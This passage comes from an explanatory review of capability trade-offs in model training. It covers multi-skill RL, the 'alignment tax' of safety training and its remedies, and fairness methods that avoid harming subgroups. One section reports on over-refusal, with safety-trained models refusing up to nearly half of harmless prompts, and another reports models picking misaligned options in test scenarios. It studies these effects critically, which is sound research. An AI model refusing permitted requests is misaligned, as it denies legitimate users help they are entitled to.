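| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Mixture | 2 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture | 0 of 5 |

The researchers chose the skills, and the number of scores varies from three to 12, so these numbers are not estimates of how often updates in general improve everything. Still, base models do far better than finished ones when the training covers a single skill.

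One reason is that a base model's skills share some weaknesses. The model has learned to continue text, so it may not reason for long enough before answering or give its answer in the required format. Training on almost any checkable task can correct this. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by 18 to 26 percentage points whichever of the four skills the model trained on. Once these shared weaknesses are gone, the remaining ones are more specific to each skill, and improving one skill is less likely to help the others, as in the earlier example of two groups who agree about only some prompts.

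The score on an untrained skill also has little room to fall. Qwen3-4B-Base solved only about 2% of the puzzles, but after training on logic it got 88% of the logic problems right, so its logic score could drop much further than its puzzle score. The choice of checkpoint can exaggerate this difference. Ding and colleagues kept the version from each round that did best on the skill they had just trained, so the next round started near a peak for that skill.

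However, a model can have too little training for reinforcement learning to work. *To Mix or To Merge* used supervised fine-tuning first because its base model could barely write well-formed code or valid tool calls. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

A finished model is not necessarily Pareto-optimal either. Both joint runs from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 improved all four skills, and the plain joint run raised mathematics from 43.2 to 64.8 and coding from 29.6 to 48.6. Such large gains suggest that the model still had a weakness that affected all four skills on these tests. That weakness may have been response length. Ding and colleagues capped responses at 16,384 tokens in training, and a model that learns to finish within a limit can improve on every task that needs long reasoning.

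Companies mostly update finished models, and they have to protect safety and other qualities as well as a handful of skills. The joint model in *To Mix or To Merge* beat Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3-4B on seven of the nine benchmarks, and by eight points on average. But it scored lower on GPQA-Diamond (53.6 versus 55.9) and on tool use (60.7 versus 65.9). Someone who used the official model mainly to operate software would probably have been worse off with the joint model.

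## What safety training costs in capability

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and this training can make the models worse at other things. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the cost, called the *alignment tax*, as a difference:

tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training),

where Φ is the score on a chosen set of capability tests, usually an average. If the tax is positive, the update is not a Pareto improvement for anyone who counts safety and Φ as the parties. If it is zero or negative, the model may still have got worse on some of the tests inside the average.

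*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Amanda Askell and colleagues with the first study of the tax, in 2021. A year later OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The InstructGPT paper reported "minimal regressions" on language tasks, as quoted in *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026). To reduce regressions, OpenAI mixed gradients from ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning, so that training continued to exercise the model's general skills.

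In 2024 Yong Lin and colleagues found that RLHF lowered scores in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models was the best remedy they tried, but a slight loss remained, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

### The safety tax in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affects reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They started from s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason at length. They fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with short, fixed thinking and a refusal, while SafeChain's examples contain long reasoning. All figures in the table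 are percentages, and the last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that each model answered harmfully.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

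Safety training lowers average accuracy by 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 points with SafeChain. This average gives equal weight to three tests with 30, 198 and 500 questions. If every question counts equally instead, the drops are 36.8 and 5.2 points. The SafeChain version got three fewer AIME problems right, which accounts for almost half of its drop under the first method and very little under the second.

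The choice of baseline matters even more. The SafeChain version scores about 16 points higher than the Qwen model from before the reasoning training, so it has no capability tax when measured against that model. However, it gives harmful answers nearly twice as often, because the reasoning training had damaged safety so much. The DirectRefusal version is safer than the Qwen model but worse on all three tests. Neither version is a Pareto improvement on either of the earlier models.

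Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. GPQA scores fell in all six runs, by 1 to 23 points. The smallest fall was two questions, which could easily be chance. Few researchers check for this. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

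### Projecting the safety gradient

One family of remedies removes the part of each safety update that would harm capability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues call their version OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment). It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small set of examples for each general ability, such as 200 examples for helpfulness and 200 for truthfulness.
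2. Convert these gradients into perpendicular vectors of length 1, *u*₁ and *u*₂, that span the same plane.
3. Compute the safety gradient *g* and subtract the part that lies in the plane: *g*′ = *g* − (*g*·*u*₁)*u*₁ − (*g*·*u*₂)*u*₂.
4. Take a training step against *g*′, and repeat the first two steps every so often, because the gradients change.

In the earlier example with two parameters, suppose loss 1 measures capability, with gradient (1, 0), and loss 2 measures safety, with gradient (−1.8, 2.4). A small step against the safety gradient lowers the safety loss by 3 per unit of distance and raises the capability loss by 0.6. The projected gradient is (0, 2.4). A small step against it lowers the safety loss by 2.4 per unit and leaves the capability loss unchanged. Sun, Zhang and colleagues prove that no other direction lowers the safety loss faster without changing the capability loss.

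This guarantee covers only the first-order, or straight-line, part of the change in loss and leaves out the damage from curvature described earlier. For instance, if the model already has its lowest possible loss on the helpfulness examples, their gradient is zero and the projection removes nothing, even though the update can still raise that loss through curvature. *The Geometry of Forgetting* analyses the reverse problem, in which later training damages alignment. It approximates the damage from a change δ in the weights by a purely second-order formula, ½δᵀ*F*δ, where the matrix *F* describes how sensitive the aligned behaviour is to each change.

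The gradients also go out of date. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues never recomputed them, the score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 3.3 to 1.5. Recomputing them every five steps kept it at 3.4. The method also protects only the abilities it has examples of. With the helpfulness gradient alone, the SimpleQA score fell to 1.9.

The researchers tested OGPSA with supervised fine-tuning, with DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses to favour the better one), and with both in sequence. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after both stages, they report an average gain of 42.7%, the mean of the percentage changes on four safety benchmarks and six capability benchmarks. Nearly 30 of the 42.7 points come from one safety benchmark, on which the score rose from 16.0 to 63.6. The average of the six capability scores fell from 56.9 to 55.0, but the same training without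 projection lowered it further, to 51.8.

The paper's main results cover 30 safety-trained models, 15 trained from a Llama model and 15 from a Qwen model, across all the methods compared. None improved on its starting model on all ten benchmarks. Every Llama model got worse at following explicit instructions, and every Qwen model got worse at language tasks with deliberately altered text.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect a network's outputs instead of its losses. They run 1,000 general prompts through the model and record the inputs *K* that reach each layer. If the layer's weights are *W* and the change Δ satisfies Δ*K* = 0, then

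(*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK*,

so the layer responds to those inputs exactly as before, no matter how large the change is. In practice, real inputs vary at least slightly in almost every direction. The method therefore treats directions with very little variation as if they had none, which makes the protection approximate. Recording more prompts preserved capability better but left less room for safety to improve.

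This method came closest to improving safety without reducing capability. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all seven safety scores improved, four of seven capability scores rose, and the other three fell by at most 0.04 points, well within the variation between repeated runs. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, all seven safety scores also improved, but five capability scores fell. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. The loss in capability can therefore depend on the model, even when the method and data are the same.

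### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suspected that much of the capability lost in safety training comes from training a model on text that another model or a person wrote. They had the model being trained, s1.1-7B, restate the reasoning and answers in each safety dataset in its own words. They kept the original wherever the restatement was too long or turned into commentary on the instructions. Then they fine-tuned the model on the resulting data.

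Training on the original DirectRefusal data cut average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the restated data cut it only to 48.7%. Average safety on three benchmarks rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original data and to 96.3% with the restated data. Restating the examples therefore prevented 30 of the 39 points of lost accuracy but lowered safety by about three points. This fits the finding from reinforcement learning that a model forgets less when it trains on answers close to its own.

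Restating the examples helped less with another dataset, STAR-1, where it reduced the capability loss from 17.1 points to 13.7, possibly because those examples already suited the model better. Xie and colleagues restated three datasets, and for each one, all four reasoning scores stayed below those of the model before safety training.

### Rewards for safe reasoning

A reasoning model can refuse a request and still reveal dangerous details in its chain of thought. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use reinforcement learning with four separate rewards for responses to harmful prompts:

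- The reasoning assesses whether the request is safe.
- Neither the reasoning nor the answer contains harmful material.
- The reasoning and the answer agree.
- The answer offers something useful, such as a safe alternative.

The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but a language model, GPT-4o, assigns them using written guidelines for each prompt. This is less strict than checking a number against the known solution to a mathematics problem.

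The model trains on safety and reasoning problems together. When the safety gradient *g*ₛ conflicts with the reasoning gradient *g*ᵣ, the method subtracts the conflicting part, as PCGrad does:

*g*ₛ′ = *g*ₛ − [min(0, *g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ) / |*g*ᵣ|²] *g*ᵣ.

When the safety and capability gradients don't conflict, it leaves the safety gradient unchanged. OGPSA always removes the overlap, even when it would have improved capability. If the safety gradient in the example were (1.8, 2.4), OGPSA would discard the 1.8 component, even though it would reduce both losses.

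Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that the total loss of reasoning performance is at most

½*L* × (the sum over all steps of the squared distance moved),

where *L* limits how fast the reasoning gradient can change. Covering the same total distance in twice as many steps, each half as long, would halve this limit. The proof assumes that the method knows the exact reasoning gradient, whereas real training estimates it from batches.

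The paper describes the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax", which is nearly right for average scores. The average over five capability tests rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. But each model got worse on at least one test. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. It scored 32.5 without the projection, so the projection recovered little of that loss.

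### Alignment data in pre-training

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and, for some, added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. They then asked the models what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The models chose the misaligned option 45% of the time without the documents and 9% with them. On topics the documents did not cover, the shares were 40% and 6%. After the same fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, they were 34% and 9%.

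The average of seven capability scores fell from 49% to 45% when the researchers included the documents throughout pre-training, and to 47% when they added them only near the end. They call this loss minimal, but some scores changed much more than the average. With the documents present throughout, accuracy on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the team trained only one of each kind and couldn't measure how much scores vary by chance.

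The table compares the main remedies with their starting points or, for pre-training, with the model that had no added documents.

| Remedy | Model | Safety scores improved | Capability scores that fell | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 0.04 |
| Null-space projection | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2.9 |
| OGPSA, both stages | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 5.2 |
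| OGPSA, both stages | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 9.6 |
| Restated DirectRefusal data | s1.1-7B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 15.8 |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7 of 7 | 2 of 5 | 2.0 |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 6.0 |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 of 7 | 2 of 5 | 3.1 |
| Documents throughout pre-training | 6.9-billion-parameter model | 1 of 1 | 6 of 7 | 11 |

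No row is a Pareto improvement if every score counts as a party and no loss is allowed. This is a harsh test. If an update had no effect on seven capabilities and each score moved up or down by chance, there would be only a 1 in 128 chance that none of them fell. The first row is consistent with a harmless update and a little noise. Falls of six or ten points are much harder to explain as noise.

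### Refusing harmless requests

Capability tests consist of mathematics, code and exam questions, which a cautious model has little reason to refuse. They therefore miss *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because it resembles a harmful one. Sun, Liu and colleagues measured over-refusal on three sets of such prompts. The table shows average results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent.

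| Training | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0 | 94.3 |
| SAVeR² without harmless prompts | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | 22.3 | 96.0 |

The safety scores in the paper's main results match those of the version trained without harmless prompts, so the model that kept its average capability almost intact apparently refused nearly half of these harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts to the training, with rewards for recognising and answering them, cut false refusals by more than half but lowered the safety score by three points. The model still refused harmless requests almost five times as often as it did before safety training.

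These prompts are deliberately confusing, so ordinary users would get far fewer refusals. But those refusals would go mainly to people whose work or questions sound dangerous, like nurses asking about overdoses. An average over all users could easily hide this difference.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2026) found that safety and preference training also makes models overconfident and their answers less varied. For a third of the 200 questions in *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct all had about the same meaning. The exact figure means little, because it ranges from 14% to 62% depending on how similar two answers must be to count as the same.

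### Predicting the tax from geometry

Young proposes a formula that would let developers estimate the tax before training. It assumes that safety and a capability each correspond to a direction in the space of the model's internal representations. Call these directions *v* and *c*, both of length 1, with an angle α between them. Training shifts the representations by δ, whose length is at most *B*. Safety then rises by *v*·δ and capability by *c*·δ. If capability must change by exactly *x*, the largest possible gain in safety is

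*x* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − *x*²).

If a developer holds capability fixed, *x* is zero and the safety gain is *B* sin α. Young defines the tax rate as cos² α, the squared overlap between the directions. When α is 90 degrees, the tax rate is zero and the developer can get the full safety gain *B* without changing capability.

Squaring discards the cosine's sign, which is the weakness of this definition. The rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, but moving straight towards safety raises capability by *B*/2 at 60 degrees and lowers it by *B*/2 at 120. At zero degrees, the formula implies that safety and capability rise together, yet Young interprets the rate of 1 as meaning that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. Young does allow elsewhere for a "negative tax", where better capability helps safety. The rate measures how strongly safety and capability are linked, and a strong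 link can benefit both. Even at 120 degrees, a shift midway between the two directions raises both by *B*/2. Only at 180 degrees does no shift improve both.

The theory is more useful for explaining how the tax depends on model size. Unrelated features overlap slightly because a model has to fit many of them into limited dimensions. If *m* unrelated capabilities have random directions in *d* dimensions, they add about *m*/*d* to the tax rate. For 100 capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.024, which would reduce the safety gain at fixed capability by only about 1%. This part of the tax shrinks as models grow, but the part due to skills that share knowledge, such as persuasive and manipulative writing, would remain. Young suggests measuring the tax for each task across a family of models of different sizes to see which kind of overlap causes it.

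All this depends on safety having a reasonably stable direction. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a direction in five small Llama and Qwen models. They compared each model's weights before and after alignment and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update along those directions. Compared with keeping a similar part along random directions, this improved mathematical performance more, but it also made the models trained on harmful answers more harmful. When they fine-tuned on a mixture of the two and removed the part along those directions, mathematical performance and harmfulness declined together.

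Any change in these directions seems to have a large effect, whatever its purpose. The result counts most against methods that try to isolate safety and lock it in place. OGPSA and null-space projection don't need to isolate safety, because they use general data to estimate what to protect. Young's formula also allows safety and capabilities to overlap. But the theory predicts a low tax when most capabilities are nearly perpendicular to safety, and the experiments make that less plausible.

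### Trade-off or side effect

The survey on trustworthiness defines the safety tax as a performance loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause. This seems too pessimistic for mathematics and code. A harmful request and an algebra problem are different inputs, so a sufficiently flexible model can refuse one and solve the other.

The experiment with restated data is the best evidence that poor training causes much of the capability loss. The original and restated examples teach the model to refuse the same requests, so the refusals can't account for most of the 39 points lost with DirectRefusal. The fixed, very short thinking in DirectRefusal's examples probably taught the model to stop reasoning. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier also found that a weighted average of a model's weights from before and after alignment can be more accurate than either version, so in those cases the aligned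 model was evidently not Pareto-optimal.

Some of the remaining capability loss may be unrelated to safety. Developers choose and tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, so almost any further training may lower the scores. Tice and colleagues suggest this as one reason for their model's lower scores, since the creators of their pre-training dataset had optimized it for several of the same benchmarks. A fair comparison would require training a second model on an equal amount of harmless text in the same style and subtracting its losses from those of the safety-trained model.

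A model faces a real trade-off when people with different intentions type the same words, such as a student and a poisoner who ask the same question about a toxin. Refusing fails the student, but answering sometimes helps the poisoner. Better training can help the model identify dangerous questions more accurately, as SAVeR² did when it learned from harmless prompts. For questions that stay ambiguous, the model can sometimes give a partial answer that helps the student but not the poisoner.

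## Whether every subgroup of people can gain

When the parties are groups of people, such as men and women or younger and older patients, a developer measures subgroup performance by scoring the model separately on each group. Fairness research has mostly tried to equalize some such measure across groups. *Demographic parity* requires the model to give each group the same share of positive decisions, such as loans granted. *Equal opportunity* requires each group to have the same true positive rate, which is the share of people who get a positive decision among those who should. *Equalized odds* also requires the same false positive rate. *Max-min fairness* instead makes the worst-off group's score as high as possible, regardless of the gap between groups.

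Equality between groups doesn't guarantee that any of them does well. A model that approves every applicant satisfies the first three criteria perfectly.

### Levelling down

*Levelling down* narrows a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, trace it to the usual method for achieving fairness, which is to pick a rate, require it to be equal across groups and otherwise maximise accuracy.

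Suppose a screening program finds 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B when the developer sets it for the highest accuracy. A more lenient threshold would find more cancers but cause more false alarms. Small changes from the most accurate setting lower accuracy only slightly, but larger changes lower it disproportionately. Assume that the loss grows with the square of the change in detection rate, in percentage points, and that the groups are equally large. Raising B's detection rate to 90% then lowers accuracy by 400 units, while raising B's to 80% and lowering A's to 80% lowers it by only 200. An optimizer that equalizes the rates with the smallest loss of accuracy will therefore produce the second result. For every thousand people in group A who have cancer, the program now misses 200 instead of 100, and the additional misses don't help anyone in group B.

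The better-off group loses even more if it is small, because its errors make up less of the total. If group B is four times as large as group A, the equal rate that minimizes total errors is 74%.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints* instead. If the developer requires a detection rate of at least 80% in every group, group A stays at 90%, group B rises to 80%, and the cost is 100 units. This is a Pareto improvement in detection rates, but it may not be one if false alarms count separately, because group B now gets more of them.

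Mittelstadt and colleagues also object to levelling down on moral grounds, because it does needless harm where performance matters in itself, as in medicine, and misses a chance to help disadvantaged people. They consider possible justifications and conclude that developers rarely do the analysis needed to rely on one. Their objection covers only losses that do nothing for the worse-off group. It doesn't apply when a university with a fixed number of places admits fewer people from one group, because that makes room for the other.

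### Fairness methods that hurt both groups

Training a neural network to treat groups more equally can lower its accuracy even for the worse-off group. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on the celebrity photographs of CelebA and penalized the difference in true positive rates between people labelled male and everyone else. As they strengthened the penalty, the difference shrank, but accuracy fell for both groups.

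Their explanation divides a group's error on new data into three parts. *N* is noise in the labels, *B* is the error that remains because the model can't fit the data (bias), and *V* is the extra error from having learned from one limited sample (variance). The gap between the groups is then

|(*N*ₐ + *B*ₐ + *V*ₐ) − (*N*ᵦ + *B*ᵦ + *V*ᵦ)|.

In a small model, the first two parts, *N* and *B*, dominate. A developer can estimate them from the training data, so methods that balance errors on those data work reasonably well. A large image classifier fits its training images almost perfectly, and each image usually has a single label, so *N* and *B* are close to zero. The gap on new images is then about |*V*ₐ − *V*ᵦ|, which a developer can't estimate from the training data. A penalty computed on those data has almost no difference between groups to reduce, but it can still disturb training and make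 the model worse for everyone. The fairness score improves even then, because a sufficiently bad classifier treats all groups alike.

When a fairness method produces a model that is worse for every group than an ordinarily trained one, going back to the ordinary model is a Pareto improvement, at least in group accuracy. Someone who values equality for its own sake could still object, since the gap between groups may widen again.

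Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) made enough comparisons in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* to count how often this happens. They tested 13 methods against carefully tuned ordinary training on seven image datasets, each divided into two groups. One method couldn't handle one of the datasets, which leaves 90 comparisons on test data.

| Result compared with ordinary training | Comparisons |
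|---|---|
| Both groups gained | 29 |
| The worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost | 9 |
| The better-off group gained and the worse-off group lost | 13 |
| Both groups lost | 39 |

Going back to ordinary training would have helped both groups in 39 of 90 cases. This was true even though the researchers tried many settings for each method and, if any of them helped both groups on validation data, picked one of those. The validation result matched the test result in only 49 cases.

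RandAugment accounts for seven of the 29 successes, one on each dataset. It trains the model on randomly distorted copies of the images, regardless of group. Zietlow and colleagues would predict these successes, because more varied training images reduce variance. They raised the accuracy of the worst-off groups on CelebA by generating extra images for those groups. Some of RandAugment's gains were tiny. On CelebA, for example, the worse-off group's accuracy rose from 83.76% to 83.89%.

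The benchmark also includes four families of models that process both images and text. In six of the eight steps from one model to the next larger one in its family, scores averaged over five datasets rose for both the worse-off and the better-off group. The step from Qwen2.5-VL 7B to 32B lowered both groups' scores, and the step from Llama 3.2 90B to Llama 4 Scout slightly lowered the better-off group's score.

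### Bias bounties

Globus-Harris and colleagues designed the bias bounties described earlier so that repairing the model for one group doesn't undo an earlier repair for another. The procedure has four steps:

1. A participant submits a rule *g*, which decides whether an input belongs to the group, and a model *h*, which is supposed to do better on that group.
2. The developer tests the pair on data kept out of training. If the group makes up a share μ of the data and *h* lowers its average loss by Δ, the overall loss falls by μΔ. The developer accepts the pair if this gain exceeds a threshold.
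3. The new model sends inputs from the group to *h* and all other inputs to the old model.
4. For each group accepted so far, the developer checks whether an earlier version of the model did better on it. If one did, the new model sends that group back to the earlier version.

The fourth step matters because groups overlap. Suppose a developer has accepted a repair for women and then receives a submission for young people. The table shows errors per hundred people in an invented case with groups of equal size.

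| Model | Young men | Young women | Older women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the submission | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| After the update for young people | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| After sending women back to the earlier version | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The developer accepts the update because it lowers the total for young people from 50 to 40, but it also raises the total for women from 20 to 40. Switching women back to the earlier version returns their total to 20 and also lowers the total for young people to 20.

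A repair can raise the errors of another group, which then needs its own repair. The process must eventually stop, because every accepted change, including repairs, lowers the overall loss by at least the threshold. When it stops, no accepted group does noticeably worse on the checking data than it did under any earlier version. If the developer makes every repair that lowers a group's error, however slightly, a group's error on the checking data never rises once the group is on the list.

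Globus-Harris and colleagues call the result a *pointer decision list*. It checks the accepted groups from newest to oldest and applies the model attached to the first one that contains the input. A repair adds a pointer to an older part of the list, so the developer doesn't have to store a second copy of that part.

### What happened on census data

The researchers tried the procedure on 2018 American census data from four states, with a different prediction task for each. In New York, the task was to predict whether someone has a job. They started with a deliberately crude model that bases its predictions on a single yes-or-no question. Then they submitted 11 groups defined by race, sex or age, each with a decision tree trained only on that group's data. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for checking.

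Errors fell substantially for most groups, and never rose for a group after its submission had been accepted. The second result is expected because the researchers measured errors on the same data they used for checking and repairs. Errors can still rise for a group that nobody has submitted yet. In the Oregon income prediction task, the error for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders rose considerably when the model gained separate parts for young and middle-aged people.

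Which submissions the checker rejected depended on the order in which they were submitted. In New York, it accepted the models for men and for women in one order and rejected both in another. In the second order, it accepted models for white, Asian, middle-aged and multiracial people that it had rejected in the first. A rejection therefore means only that the submitted model didn't beat the current one, which may already serve the group well because of earlier updates. A better model may still exist.

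The final overall error differed by only 0.04 percentage points between the two orders, but the final error for Black people differed by 6.5 points. The order can therefore determine who gains most, even when no update harms any of the accepted groups.

Globus-Harris and colleagues also ran a trial with 83 students in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams had 15 updates accepted, which lowered overall error from 28.0% to 16.7%. The first two updates, one for all men and one for all women, together replaced the whole starting model and produced about 97% of that reduction. Later updates covered narrower groups, such as office clerks. The last covered 0.09% of people, whom a classifier had picked out by predicting the model's mistakes. As with base and finished language models, gains for everyone were easiest to find while the model was crude. Some of the smallest gains may reflect overfitting,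 because the teams could see their scores on the data used to check updates.

### What the guarantee needs

The model needs information about which groups each new input belongs to. This is easy to get when the inputs are census records that list age and sex. It is harder to get when a chatbot has no information about its user, and some developers may not be allowed to use such information even if they have it.

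The guarantee is also weaker for new data than for the checking data. On new data, a group's average loss can exceed its best earlier level by up to ε/μ, where ε is the chosen tolerance and μ is the group's share of the population. If loss is measured from 0 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, this limit is 0.02 for a group that makes up half the population. For a group that makes up 2%, it is 0.5, which is hardly any protection.

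Lowering the tolerance takes far more data, because the number of examples in the proof grows with 1/ε³. For a thousand submissions, a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1.3 billion examples. The proof covers participants who adapt their submissions to the checker's answers in the worst possible way, so a real program could probably use far fewer. Accepting ten times as many submissions would hardly change the number of examples needed.

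Finally, the model grows with every accepted update. The proof limits the list to 2/ε entries, where ε is the tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows up to 200. Each input needs only one of the attached models, though the program may have to check many group rules to find it. This growth is manageable when the attached models are decision trees, but if each were a large language model, storage alone could make the method impractical.

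### Separate experts and shared models

A developer can apply the same idea to a fixed set of groups. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues train an expert for each group, with its own classifier and internal representations that separate the groups. The system then uses either the expert or the ordinary model for each group, depending on their validation scores. Because the ordinary model is always available, the system has a harmless option for every group.

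In tests on medical images and faces, the method raised both the overall score and the worst-off group's score, on average, in all ten combinations of dataset and grouping. The published gaps between groups suggest that the best-off group's score didn't fall in any of the ten. Each of the seven competing fairness methods lowered the overall score at least once.

However, the averages don't show a small loss in one of the three runs on eye scans grouped by sex. In that run, the system chose the expert for both groups, and one group's score on test data fell from 83.80 to 83.66. In another run, it kept the ordinary model for a group that would have done better with the expert. The system can always avoid harm by keeping the ordinary model, but it has to judge from limited data when to do so.

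*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) aims to get the benefit of separate experts from a single model that doesn't need group labels when in use. It applies this method to reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train language models. People with unusual preferences contribute little of the training data, so a reward model tends to predict their choices badly.

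The method first trains one model on everyone's choices, then trains a copy further on the minority's choices. A final model learns to reproduce the first model's predictions for majority users and the copy's predictions for minority users. It receives each user's identifier and some of their past choices, so it can often work out what a user prefers without being told their group. A reward model can predict different choices for different users, even though the groups disagree about which answers are better.

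The table gives accuracy in percent on two datasets. The personalized model has the same design as PAFO's and also receives information about the user, which the standard model does not receive.

| Dataset and group | Standard model | Personalized model | PAFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM, minority | 56.67 | 70.33 | 75.00 |
| Personal-LLM, majority | 87.88 | 89.29 | 91.06 |
| DSP, minority | 31.47 | 69.67 | 74.47 |
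| DSP, majority | 78.76 | 78.40 | 78.72 |

PAFO harmed neither group on either dataset compared with the personalized model. Against the standard model, the only loss was a 0.04-point drop in the majority's accuracy on DSP, which may be noise. The minority gained 43 points on that dataset.

Simpler approaches had a much clearer trade-off. The minority specialist alone reached 82.73% accuracy for the minority on DSP but only 49.41% for the majority. Giving minority examples more weight in training raised the minority's accuracy to 72.73% and lowered the majority's to 76.38%. Zhao and colleagues combine three minority types into one group and two majority types into another, so one of the five could have lost accuracy without it showing in the published scores.

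### When one rule has to serve everyone

The hardest case is a single decision rule that can't use group membership, directly or through other information. Suppose a model predicts the risk of a disease from symptoms alone. Among patients with certain symptoms, 20% of the younger and 60% of the older ones have the disease, and there are four times as many younger patients. Ordinary training with squared error leads the model to predict the overall average, 28%, for all of them.

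| Prediction for younger patients | Prediction for older patients | Avoidable loss, younger | Avoidable loss, older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 28% | 0.0064 | 0.1024 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The avoidable loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the group's true rate. Any shared prediction between 20% and 60% is Pareto-optimal, since moving it towards one group's rate moves it away from the other's. Raising the prediction from 28% to 40% makes the two groups' losses equal, but the younger patients' loss becomes about six times as large. If the model may use age, it can predict 20% for younger patients and 60% for older ones, which is better for both groups than any shared prediction between those rates.

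The same reasoning covers more complicated rules. Ordinary training minimizes a weighted sum of the groups' losses, with each group's share of the data as its weight. Once training has reached the minimum, any other permitted model that lowers one group's loss must raise another's, because otherwise its weighted sum would be below the minimum. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, use this result to avoid fairness methods that waste performance.

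They trained logistic regressions to predict employment from American census data, and penalized the models for treating similar people differently. Logistic regressions are simple enough for training to reach the minimum. On all three samples they tried, the penalty moved the models well away from the curve of Pareto-optimal ones. A developer with such a model could lower the loss for either men or women without raising it for the other group.

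Their own method, BADR, considers only models that minimize some weighted sum of the groups' losses, and looks for the weights that make the model fairest by a chosen measure. To adjust the weights, it estimates how changing them would change the trained model. If *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss and *g*ₐ is the gradient of group *a*'s loss, a small increase in that group's weight moves the trained model in the direction −*H*⁻¹*g*ₐ. BADR calculates whether this would make the model fairer and changes the weight accordingly. It does this during training, so it doesn't have to retrain the model for every set of weights.

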